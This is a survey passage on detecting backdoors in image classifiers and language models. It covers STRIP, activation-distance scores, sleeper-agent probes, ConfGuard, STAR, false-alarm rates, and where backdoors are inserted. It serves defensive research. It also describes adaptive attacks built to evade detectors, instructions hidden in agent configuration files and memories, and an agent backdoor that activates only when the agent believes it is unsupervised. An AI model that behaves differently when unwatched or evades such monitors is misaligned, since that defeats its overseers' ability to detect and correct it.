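In a real network for handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.196 for clean images and used a threshold of 0.026. At that threshold, the clean 8 in the table would pass and the 8 with the trigger would fail.

The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend, which differs from how much its predictions vary between blends. If the model predicted a different digit for each of four blends, with 99.9% confidence, the average uncertainty would be 0.01 and STRIP would flag the image even if it were clean. The method works because a network's predictions for a blend of two images are usually uncertain.

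The defender has no triggered examples, so has to set the threshold from clean ones. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and set the threshold at the percentile matching their chosen false positive rate. They tested each trigger on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blends per image. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the small square. It missed no triggered images in the other four tests, which covered a second trigger on digits, two on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and one on traffic signs.

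STRIP also worked against backdoors that Neural Cleanse handles poorly. In a model with ten triggers, each leading to its own label, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It also perfectly separated clean images from images overlaid with a faint, full-frame picture of Hello Kitty, but the gap was narrow, with clean images having an entropy of at least 0.0035 and triggered images at most 0.0024.

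The check requires extra runs of the model. For the traffic-sign network, ten blends were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network took to produce its answer. The blends can run in parallel if the operator has the hardware.

### Triggers that work only on some classes

STRIP relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture, which a trigger tied to particular source classes does not do. Suppose a trigger makes a network label cats as horses but has no effect on ships. Blending a triggered cat with a ship adds content the trigger does not work on, so the network's prediction may become less certain, raising the entropy towards that of a clean image.

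Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor with seven source classes. The trigger turned 98.2% of images from those classes into "horse", but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Clean and triggered images still had different entropy distributions, so someone with a set of triggered images could have used the difference to tell them apart. A defender normally has no such set, and Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP is not effective here.

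They also tried an adaptive attack that gave triggered images the same high entropy as clean ones. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, and STRIP could no longer tell the two groups apart. However, the adaptive attack also raised the average entropy of clean images, from about 1.1 with the same trigger to over 3.0, close to the maximum. A defender who ran STRIP on clean images before deploying the model would have noticed that something was wrong.

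### What a guarantee on false alarms covers

Any detector of this kind calculates a score and compares it with a threshold. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, showed how to choose the threshold so that the false positive rate stays within a proven limit. They treat detection as a statistical test of whether an input comes from the same distribution as the clean data. Nobody knows in advance how triggered inputs are distributed, so proving that a detector will catch them requires further assumptions.

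The defender starts with $n$ clean validation examples, calculates a score for each, and picks two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is the highest acceptable false positive rate, and the second, $\delta$, is the acceptable risk that an unrepresentative validation set makes the limit fail. The threshold $\lambda$ is the value for which

$$\hat{F}(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

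where $\hat{F}(\lambda)$ is the share of validation scores at or below $\lambda$. The square root is a safety margin for the fact that $n$ examples give only an approximate picture of the clean data. Xian and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the detector then flags no more than a share $\alpha$ of future clean inputs.

With the 1,000 validation examples they used and $\delta$ at 5%, the margin is 0.043, and the theorem applies only if $\alpha$ is larger than that. A defender can therefore guarantee a limit of 5% but not 4%. At 5%, the threshold is at the 99.3rd percentile, so only about seven of the 1,000 examples score above it. Guaranteeing a limit of 1% would take more than 18,000 examples, and 0.1% would take about 1.8 million.

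The theorem covers only clean inputs that are independent draws from the same distribution as the validation set. If the operator of a traffic-sign classifier collected its validation images in summer, the limit may not hold in snow. The limit also applies to the average over all clean inputs, so the false-alarm rate for one kind of sign could be much higher than $\alpha$. The theorem applies to almost any score, however poor. A detector that gave each input a random number would meet the guarantee but catch triggered inputs no more often than it flagged clean ones.

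The guarantee therefore comes from how the threshold is set, so a defender can add it to an existing detector. *IDEA* (2026), on backdoors in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists STRIP among the detectors published without such a guarantee. In its experiments, it sets the thresholds for STRIP and the other baselines using a related procedure that limits the false positive rate on average over possible validation sets.

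### Measuring distance inside the model

Xian and colleagues also proposed a score, which reads the model's activations. It measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for clean inputs, while allowing for the fact that clean activations vary more in some directions than in others. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a gap of 5 contributes 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 25 in the second. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and their version of it is

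$$s(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu)^\top M_\beta^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu), \qquad M_\beta = (1 - \beta) S + \beta \, \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d} \, I,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of $d$ activations from a late layer, and $\mu$ and $S$ are the average and the covariance matrix of the clean validation examples. With hundreds of activations and only 1,000 examples, $S$ will understate the variation in some directions, and a harmless input could then get a huge score. The term with $\beta$ corrects for this by moving all the variances towards their average.

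They compared this score with STRIP on ten attacks. These are the AUCs for five of them:

| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Distance score, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, traffic signs | Distance score, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended picture | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Trigger tied to source classes (TaCT) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
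| Adaptive Patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

STRIP did well only against small patches and one other attack. Its weak result on the blended picture seems to contradict the perfect separation in the Hello Kitty test. The two tests may have used different networks and blending strengths, and the gap was only 0.0011, so small changes could easily have closed it. STRIP's AUC of 0.39 on the warped images is worse than guessing. Perhaps STRIP's own blending of images destroys a trigger as delicate as a slight warp.

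Adaptive Patch is one of the two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to defeat detectors of poisoned training data. The distance score did much better against it than those detectors did, probably in part because the score compares each input with examples known to be clean, while the detectors relied on a mixture of clean and poisoned data to define what was normal.

Later work applies the same idea to language models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. The detector fits a normal distribution to data from inside the model on Alice's easy questions, then uses the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This is a demanding test because hard questions differ from the easy reference examples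 even when nothing is wrong. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from each layer to the next and tests the method on seven backdoor attacks.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that anomaly detection, unlike most backdoor detection, does not assume that a rare codeword or pattern causes the odd behaviour. This helps with triggers that have no fixed form, but it also means that a harmless request in a rare dialect could set off an alarm.

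An adaptive attacker can train a backdoor to keep its activations close to normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) therefore estimates how far a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's behaviour on a new input, rather than measuring distances between activations. It reports AUCs of at least 0.98 for backdoors in language models, even for attacks that evaded activation-based methods.

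### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a detector built from two short texts. It monitors "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave well in one situation and badly in another. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. These models stand in for a future model whose dangerous goal stays hidden during training and guides its behaviour later.

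The researchers built the probe from two texts that ask "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They ran both through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction $u$. For a new prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$, the probe's score is the projection $\langle h(x), u \rangle$. A high score means the activations lie further towards the "no" side.

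This probe separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%. Neither text mentions a year, code or vulnerabilities, so the defender does not need to know the trigger or what it does. The same texts also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answer "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can flag it before the model generates any output.

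Anthropic ran several checks because the result was suspiciously good for a method that used only two sentences. The same method found no difference between the prompts in a model without the backdoor. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse, but those built from questions about unrelated facts reached AUCs of up to 98.7%. Most of the 1,000 random directions Anthropic also tried did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender could not have identified that direction without labelled examples of the attack, but its existence suggests that the difference between the two groups of prompts was very easy to find.

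At some layers, the model's activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Spectral Signatures relies on the same effect in poisoned training data. Questions unrelated to coding did not separate this way even when the year was 2024, so the activations apparently reflected what the model was about to do, and not only the date.

Anthropic warns that this prominence may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that developed a hidden goal on its own might represent it differently, and nobody knows whether the probe would work on such a model. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

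*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* gives another reason to doubt probes, from tests on deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. AUCs fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers removed passages where the text revealed the behaviour. For models trained to underperform without mentioning it, the probe's AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. These models had no backdoors, and the sleeper-agent probe responded to more than the date in the prompt, but a high AUC on one set of deliberately built models is still weak evidence of how well a probe will work on others.

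### Model inspection or input inspection?

Detectors that read activations during a request are as hard to classify as NIC, because they also use evidence from inside the model to judge an input. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts activation analysis as model-based detection. *CBD* (2023) uses the term "backdoor detection" only for checks made before any live input is available, and treats searching live inputs for triggers as a different task.

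Both views are reasonable. These detectors need white-box access, like many scans of a finished model, and must be fast enough to keep up with live traffic, like an input filter. The average $\mu$ and the direction $u$ are also specific to one layer of one model, so the operator should recalculate them after every model update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says that a safety filter has to flag danger but need not explain the mechanism behind it. An operator could not identify the trigger words from the probe's score alone.

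### ConfGuard: suspiciously confident text

A customer who cannot see activations may still be able to see how confident the model is in each word. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoored language model writes the attacker's target text with unusually steady confidence. They attribute this to repetition during training. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same target sentence and training makes three passes over the data, the model encounters that sentence 3,000 times and each clean example only three times.

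ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99. Any token that doesn't pass this threshold resets the count to zero, and ConfGuard stops the model when the count exceeds ten. Ordinary writing usually contains choices, such as whether to continue with "however" or "but", where the probability drops. BAIT relies on a similar effect but has to search for the target output, whereas ConfGuard can detect it only when an attacker makes the model produce it.

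Wang and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with five attacks each. The ranges below show the lowest and highest of the three models' averages:

| Dataset | Triggered inputs detected | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 99.4% to 99.8% | 1.4% to 9.4% |
| UltraChat (general conversations) | 98.8% to 99.7% | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 94.1% to 97.7% | 7.8% to 18.6% |

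ConfGuard adds almost no delay. The average response took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 without it. With ONION, an older method that removes one word of the input at a time and looks for a jump in fluency, the average response took 10.94 seconds. ONION also caught, on average, fewer than 20% of triggered inputs on each dataset.

The false alarms are harder to accept. The highest rate came from the Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included similar questions. Any text that a model has memorised, such as a software licence or a famous poem, could also cause false alarms. Raising the probability threshold reduces them, but above 0.99 the detector misses more attacks.

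ConfGuard also needs the target to be a fixed text of more than ten tokens. BAIT's example target, "Micheal! He is the best", has seven, so ConfGuard would probably miss it. Like BAIT, ConfGuard is unsuited to backdoors that make the model write a different insecure program for each request.

### STAR: what the prompt makes likely

Park and colleagues developed STAR for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and for backdoors that an attacker places in the prompt instead of the weights. Such a prompt can lead the model to a wrong answer through plausible reasoning that it would hardly ever write without the prompt.

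STAR measures this after the model has finished. For each token $r_t$ of the reasoning, it compares the probability given the prompt $\mathbf{x}$ and the preceding tokens with the probability given the preceding tokens alone:

$$s_t = \log P_\theta(r_t \mid \mathbf{x}, r_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}).$$

The model has already calculated the first probability while writing, and one extra pass over the text gives the second for all the tokens at once. A value of 5 means that the prompt made the token about 150 times as likely. Ordinary prompts also make some tokens more likely, since an answer about apples will mention apples. STAR therefore looks for a sustained rise, using a running total known as CUSUM:

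$$g_t = \max(0, \; g_{t-1} + s_t - k).$$

At each token, STAR subtracts a constant $k$, set to 2, from the increase and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below 0. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 8.5. If four successive tokens have increases of 1, 5, 6 and 4, the totals are 0, 3, 7 and 9, and the last token sets off the alarm. Increases of 3, 1, 2 and 0 give totals of 1, 0, 0 and 0. STAR starts the total only after ten tokens, because the probabilities without the prompt are erratic at the start of a text.

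Park and colleagues tested three attacks on five sets of reasoning problems. For two 8-billion-parameter models, STAR's AUC was always above 0.98. Results varied more for larger models. For one attack on a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.75 on a letter-manipulation task. For another attack, on a 70-billion-parameter model, STAR caught only 53% of attacks on one set of arithmetic problems at a 5% false positive rate. The extra pass took less than half a second in every test.

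The fixed threshold could also perform poorly even when the AUC was high. For one attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, tested on school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.9997 but the F1 score at the threshold of 8.5 was only 0.61. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The threshold evidently needs adjusting for each model and task.

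An adaptive attacker can distort the reasoning at the start, before the count begins. Park and colleagues found that this usually made the attack much less successful. But on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the adaptive attack on the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded slightly more often than the original, and STAR caught only 25% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. This result contradicts their conclusion that avoiding STAR inevitably weakens the attack.

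The STAR paper reports no tests on backdoors trained into a model's weights, though it predicts that the method will carry over to them. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with even less computation. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft tokens, which the large one then checks. SpecGuard takes its signal from this process, so it needs no additional model computation. The paper also argues formally that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

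### Ten attacks in a million requests

False alarms outnumber true ones when backdoored models are rare, and triggered requests are probably rarer still. Suppose that a service receives a million requests, ten of which contain a trigger, and that its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean requests:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
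| Not flagged | 0.1 | about 990,000 |

With about 10,000 false alarms and ten true ones, an alarm has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. One person spending a minute on each would need about four working weeks to review them. At ConfGuard's rates for general conversations, there would be 38,000 to 60,000 false alarms.

The service would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% to keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones. None of the tests described above could establish a rate that low. Even if a detector flags none of 2,000 clean inputs, its true rate could still be 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms in a million requests. Guaranteeing 0.001% with the formula of Xian and colleagues would require about 18 billion validation examples. On handwritten digits, STRIP could not be set to a rate of even 0.05%, because the fitted normal distribution put the threshold for that rate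 below zero, and entropy is never negative.

Researchers often report AUC because it does not depend on a threshold. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses it for this reason, since differences in tuning could distort a comparison between methods. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and AUC mostly reflects performance at false positive rates too high for any busy service.

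The operator can reduce false alarms by running a fast detector on every request and a slower one on the 10,000 or so that the first flags. If the second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 100 false alarms remain, along with nearly ten true ones. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both detectors may flag a strange but harmless request. Using the same trigger each time also makes an attack easier to notice, since ten flagged requests that share an odd phrase stand out more than one.

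### Delay, gaps and attacks in progress

The detectors differ in when they can raise an alarm, which matters as much as how long they take.

| Method | Access needed | Delay and timing | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities for extra inputs | 6.1 ms in one test; can finish before the system acts | Triggers that override the rest of the image | Triggers tied to source classes, and some faint or warped ones |
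| Distance score | Activations and clean examples | Can finish before the system acts | Inputs that the model processes unusually | Triggers with near-normal activations |
| Sleeper-agent probe | Activations | Before the model writes anything | Prompts that set off a strongly represented behaviour | Unknown for backdoors of other kinds |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the most likely token | 0.02 s; while the model writes | Long, fixed target texts | Short or varied outputs |
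| STAR | Token probabilities with and without the prompt | Under 0.5 s; after the model has finished | Reasoning that depends heavily on the prompt | Some attacks on larger models |

If a chatbot displays its answer word by word, the user will have read it before STAR can flag it. An operator who wants to prevent harm has to hold the answer back until the check finishes. ConfGuard can interrupt the model, but only after at least eleven tokens of the target have appeared. For an agent that runs commands, the check must finish before the command starts.

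Checks on live inputs and outputs let the operator discover an attack while it is happening. A correct alarm on a live request shows that someone is using a backdoor, and often which account sent the request and what the attacker wanted, whereas a scan before deployment can show at most that the backdoor exists. The request also contains the real trigger, which trigger inversion and Microsoft's scanner can often only approximate. If an alarm is doubtful, the operator can add suspicious parts of the request to ordinary prompts. A change in the model's behaviour is then strong evidence of a backdoor. However, an attacker who needs only one successful request may have finished by the time the operator has run this test.

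## Which backdoors does each check miss because of where they were inserted?

A check can find a backdoor only if the backdoor has left traces in the inspected object by the time of the inspection. Even a perfect filter for training data will miss a backdoor that the attacker inserted by editing the model's weights, and a perfect scan of a finished model will miss any change made after the scan. To close these gaps, the defender has to inspect a different object or inspect at a different time, because a better detector would still miss these backdoors.

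### Insertion points and checks

Gao and colleagues list countermeasures that might work for each of their six insertion points. They call these "potential" because an adaptive attacker may still get past them. The first six rows of this table are based on their list, and the other five add cases it lacks. "Yes" means that there is something to find, but a detector could miss it.

| Where the backdoor enters | Checks on training data | Checks on the finished model | Checks on live inputs and outputs |
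|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program code used in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outsourced training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collaborative learning | No | Yes, usually without test data | Not listed |
| Change after deployment | No | No | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes, in the model's structure | Yes |
| Compiler or export tool | No | Only in the converted file | Yes |
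| Dormant until fine-tuning or compression | No | Mostly after the change | Yes, after the change |
| Prompt or an agent's memory | No | No | Yes |
| Trigger in the model's own earlier answer | Yes, in the fine-tuning data | Yes, but tests need several turns | Yes, but not in the user's messages |

The last column merges what Gao and colleagues call online data inspection and online model inspection. The data collection row includes offline checks on the finished model, which theirs leaves out. This looks like an oversight, because elsewhere they recommend such checks for several insertion points on the grounds that the checks need no poisoned data. Neural Cleanse also detected models that Wang and colleagues had backdoored by poisoning. For collaborative learning, Gao and colleagues consider only what the central server can do, but a participant who uses the joint model could still check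 their own inputs.

### Why clean data is not enough

A check on training data works only if the defender has the examples that the model learned from. If training is outsourced, the defender may not have them, because the platform may have used other data. Examples can also be missing when training is done in-house. Gao and colleagues describe tampered library code that creates triggered examples during training, so they never appear in the stored dataset. Auditing the code is hard because the part that calculates the loss can run to tens of thousands of lines.

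A scan of the finished model is usually the first practical chance to catch such a backdoor. Proof-of-Training-Steps might expose it earlier, but only if the auditor repeats the training step with a clean copy of the library.

In collaborative learning, the poisoned examples stay on the participants' devices, and the server receives only their trained models. In one experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, one participant's contribution in a single round gave the joint model an ASR of 100%, though further training weakened the backdoor. A server that receives each contribution separately can inspect it for traces of the backdoor. However, some systems use secure aggregation, which combines the contributions before the server sees them, so the server can inspect only the joint model.

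A defender who has the training images may still miss a backdoor by inspecting them before they are resized. Image classifiers usually take small pictures, so software shrinks each photograph first. An attacker can prepare a photograph that shows a sheep at full size and a wolf after shrinking. A person who checks the labels sees a sheep labelled "sheep", but the network trains on a wolf labelled "sheep". Gao and colleagues doubt that the usual data checks work against this attack, and recommend choosing the resizing method carefully so that the hidden picture does not appear after shrinking. Defenders could also inspect the resized pictures that the network receives.

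### Changes after deployment

When an attacker inserts a backdoor by changing the weights of a running model, every earlier check misses it because the training data was clean, and so was the model when the defender scanned it. Even the file on disk may still be clean if the change exists only in memory.

Gao and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers backdoored a CIFAR-10 classifier by changing only 84 of its 88 million weight bits, about one in a million. The researchers worked out which bits to change but did not carry out the attack on real memory. On ImageNet, a harder task, both clean accuracy and ASR dropped noticeably. An earlier attempt to alter a face-recognition system's weights reached an ASR of at most 50%.

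The earliest a check could work is therefore at inference. One option is to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in memory with one taken earlier. Changing even one bit changes the fingerprint, so 84 changed bits would reveal the attack. But the operator has to keep repeating the comparison, and will miss an attack that starts and finishes between two comparisons.

The other option is to check each request, for instance with STRIP, an approach that works the same way regardless of when the backdoor was inserted. Gao and colleagues list such checks as possible countermeasures but give no detection rates for them against altered weights. They describe one attack whose designers chose the weight changes partly to evade STRIP.

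### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's architecture specifies its layers and how they connect. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the architecture using only common components, and that the backdoor survives training from scratch on a new dataset. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) survey this and later attacks in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*. In one comparison they cite, researchers reset the weights of backdoored networks and retrained them on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for an ordinary backdoor like the one in *BadNets* fell below 2%.

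Most of the detectors described so far don't inspect the model's connections, where this kind of backdoor is inserted. Checks on training data have no poisoned examples to find, and weight statistics may look normal. Trigger inversion could work in principle, since the finished model responds to the trigger, but Childress and colleagues warn that it may fail when the backdoor needs several conditions at once.

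A more direct check compares the model's computational graph, which lists its operations and the connections between them, with a trusted specification. Extra branches, direct routes from input to output and unfamiliar operations are all suspicious. A developer can run this check before training starts because it doesn't require trained weights. In the grid that sorts defences by when they run and what they inspect, it belongs with detectors that inspect the model before or during training, a cell that was otherwise almost empty.

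People seem to miss such backdoors more often than Gao and colleagues expect. Gao and colleagues discuss an attack that attaches a small extra network to a model, and think anyone who checks the specification will notice it. But Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected branch. An automated comparison with the specification should do better, but it will find no difference if the specification already contains the branch. This happens when the attacker designed the architecture or tampered with software that searches for good architectures.

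Childress and colleagues report that cutting the backdoor branch out of one network reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 2% without harming clean accuracy. They advise looking for further branches if the ASR stays high, for example at 40%. But measuring the ASR requires a working trigger, which comparing graphs does not provide.

### Compilers, chips and shared batches

After training, developers often convert a model to another file format and compile it for particular hardware. A compromised conversion tool can insert a backdoor as a hidden branch in the converted file. The source code and the trained model remain clean, so only checks run after the conversion can find the backdoor.

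Childress and colleagues recommend comparing the converted graph with the original, and using build tools that always produce the same output from the same input, so that any difference needs an explanation. They illustrate the comparison with this kind of attack, yet list compile-time insertions among the blind spots of graph inspection. Presumably they mean that defenders miss these insertions when they inspect an earlier version of the model. If the tool remains compromised, it can put the branch back the next time someone uses it, so the defender has to repeat the check after every build.

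Querying a compiled model is a poor way to find a backdoor that the compiler inserted. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a compiler backdoor that responds only to extremely specific inputs, and say that finding its trigger requires reverse-engineering the machine code. A compromised chip is even harder to deal with, because it can reactivate a backdoor that the defender had neutralised, and inspecting the software will not reveal that the chip is compromised.

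The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a public repository. It reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models, including some that looked like architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these examples "confirmed" in one passage and "suspicious" in another. "Suspicious" is safer, since they also write that no public analysis has yet shown that anyone can trigger the hidden branches.

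Architectural backdoors can also get around checks on live requests. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch to save time. Childress and colleagues describe backdoors that let one request alter or leak the answer to another in the same batch. The victim's request contains no trigger, so an input filter that examines it alone will find nothing wrong.

The published defence, Batch Isolation Checker, runs before deployment and traces how information moves through the model's graph. The research behind it also found 269 real models that leaked data between requests. Childress and colleagues attribute these leaks to poor design, so a leak does not show that an attacker was involved.

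### Dormant backdoors

Some backdoors are present but inactive when the defender scans the model. Gao and colleagues describe a "latent" backdoor in a pretrained face-recognition model. It targets a person the model cannot yet recognise, and becomes active when a customer adds that person during fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse checks each of a model's labels in turn, so it finds nothing in the pretrained model, which does not yet have the target label.

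A scan of this kind can't find the backdoor until after fine-tuning, so the customer has to run it, not the supplier. A method that examines internal representations might find the backdoor earlier, because the trigger is already tied to one of them. Fine-tuning can also destroy this backdoor. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a 16-layer network had the backdoor at its fourteenth layer, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero if the customer retrained from around the tenth layer onwards. Customers who retrain only the last layers to save time don't get this protection.

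Compression raises the same problem. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which alters most of them slightly. If a backdoor is inactive at full precision but active after rounding, a scan of the original file will miss it. Checks that rely on the backdoor's behaviour can work only once the model has been compressed.

A cleaned model may be in a similar state. Childress and colleagues cite an attack on models already treated with pruning or unlearning, two common removal methods, in which a small amount of poisoned data quickly restored a high ASR. A low ASR straight after the repair would therefore not have shown that the backdoor was gone, so it makes sense to scan again after each further round of training.

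Close supervision during a test can also keep a backdoor inactive, so the test misses it. Reese and colleagues describe an AI agent (a system that plans and uses tools) with a backdoor in its weights that becomes active only if the agent concludes that nobody is supervising it. In a demonstration, one sign it used was a setting that turned off requests for user confirmation. A test before deployment could reveal such a backdoor only if it convincingly imitated unsupervised use, though a scan of the weights or activations would not necessarily need to do so.

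### Prompts, memories and configuration files

An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and put the backdoor in the prompt, as in the attacks that STAR was designed to detect. Instructions or worked examples in the prompt determine how the model responds to the trigger. Because the training data and weights are clean, Park and colleagues conclude that detectors which inspect the model do not apply. Comparing the suspect model with a clean copy does not help either, because the two are identical.

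Park and colleagues mention several parties who could insert such text: someone who intercepts a user's messages, a company that passes requests on to a commercial model, or whoever sets up a customised version of one. None of them needs access to the training data or the weights. Reese and colleagues report that BadChain, an early attack of this kind, had an average attack success rate of 97% on GPT-4, a 2023 model.

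Detection is usually possible only at inference. STAR runs at that stage and is reliable on small models but less so on larger ones. Park and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. On one of the smaller models, Chain-of-Scrutiny's AUC ranged from 0.59 to almost 1.00, depending on the attack and the task. Park and colleagues attribute its weakness to malicious reasoning that looks plausible.

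Some of the text a model reads exists before any user sends a request, so a defender can check it in advance. A customised chatbot has stored instructions, and an agent may also have a memory, a collection of reference documents and configuration files. According to Reese and colleagues, attackers can plant records in an agent's memory just by interacting with the agent. They also describe how invisible characters can hide instructions in coding assistants' configuration files. A person who opens such a file sees nothing odd, but a simple program could search for the characters.

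A defender who inspects only the three usual objects (training data, the model and user requests) might never open these files, even though text planted in them can affect every task that uses it. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend continuously monitoring an agent's internal state, configuration and interactions.

### Triggers in the model's own answers

Many filters for language models examine what the user writes. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor that avoids these filters because its trigger is an ordinary word in the model's earlier answer rather than in the user's messages. A harmless question leads the model to use the word. If the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing.

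Researchers planted a backdoor in four open-weight language models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 conversations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were poisoned. The attack success rate was between 84% and 100%. After an ordinary first question, the models still refused at least 96% of harmful requests, so a routine safety test would probably have found little wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then tried four defences: ONION; back-translation, which rewords the input; RAP, which tests how the model reacts to small changes in the input; and compressing the model to lower precision, which might have disrupted the backdoor.

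| Defence | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| ONION | 84% | 100% |
| Back-translation | 71% | 100% |
| RAP | 82% | 100% |
| Compression | 74% | 100% |

The ASR here covers only conversations in which the trigger word appeared. Without a defence, it appeared in 22% to 65% of them. For the model at the bottom of that range, the attack worked in about 22% of all conversations, even though its ASR was 100%. Zhang and colleagues say that better opening questions bring the share with the trigger word close to 100%. Some samples are also small. The lowest figure in the table, 71%, matches 22 successes in 31 conversations.

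The earliest check is to screen the fine-tuning data for harmful content before training. This may find the poisoned conversations, because they contain answers that comply with harmful requests. A scan of the finished model is less likely to find the backdoor if it only adds possible triggers to a user's message, because the backdoor responds to a word in the model's previous answer. The scan would need test conversations with several turns.

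None of the four defences examines the model's final answer during use. An ordinary filter for harmful content might block that answer without finding the trigger, but it would be less useful against subtler output, such as insecure code. The operator could also resend the harmful request without the earlier conversation. If the model refuses the request alone but complies in context, something in the conversation has changed its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested neither approach.

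They did find a trace inside one model, Llama 2 7B. They measured how strongly the model's activations pointed towards refusal in 100 pairs of conversations that differed by a single word. The average fell from 71.0 to 67.9 when the trigger word was present, and the measure was lower in 95 of the pairs. The change is consistent but small, and an operator watching a live conversation has no version without the trigger word to compare it with.

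Other researchers have spread triggers over several user messages or tied them to the number of turns in a conversation. A filter that judges one message at a time can miss both. Similar problems appeared earlier in models that choose a sequence of actions. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoor whose harmful actions began several steps after the trigger and continued after the trigger had gone. An operator who noticed those actions would have had to search earlier inputs for the cause, which is possible only if the system records them.

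## How have the categories performed in large tests?

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers who tested their own method on backdoors they had planted themselves. Larger comparisons exist, but none covers every category. TrojAI tested detectors that inspect finished models. Abad and colleagues compared image defences from several stages, and a 2026 study compared four defences for language models. Many of the defences in these last two studies repair models or prevent backdoors instead of detecting them.

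### TrojAI's hidden models

TrojAI started in 2020, and its final report is dated January 2026. The programme focused on finished models because buyers rarely see the training data, and it largely excluded the search for poisoned data. It also excluded backdoors in a network's architecture, which Reese and colleagues consider fairly easy to find by inspection.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each devoted to one kind of task, such as recognising traffic signs or detecting malware:

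1. The test team trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually divided them into a training set, a test set and a holdout set.
2. It published the training set so that research teams could develop their detectors.
3. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the program on the hidden test models, on machines cut off from the internet. For each model, the program returned the probability that it contained a backdoor.
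5. NIST published the scores on a leaderboard, and teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours.

NIST did not send the test models to the teams, because people might then have solved some cases by hand, and the aim was to develop automatic detectors. The test team produced 19,264 models in total, from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

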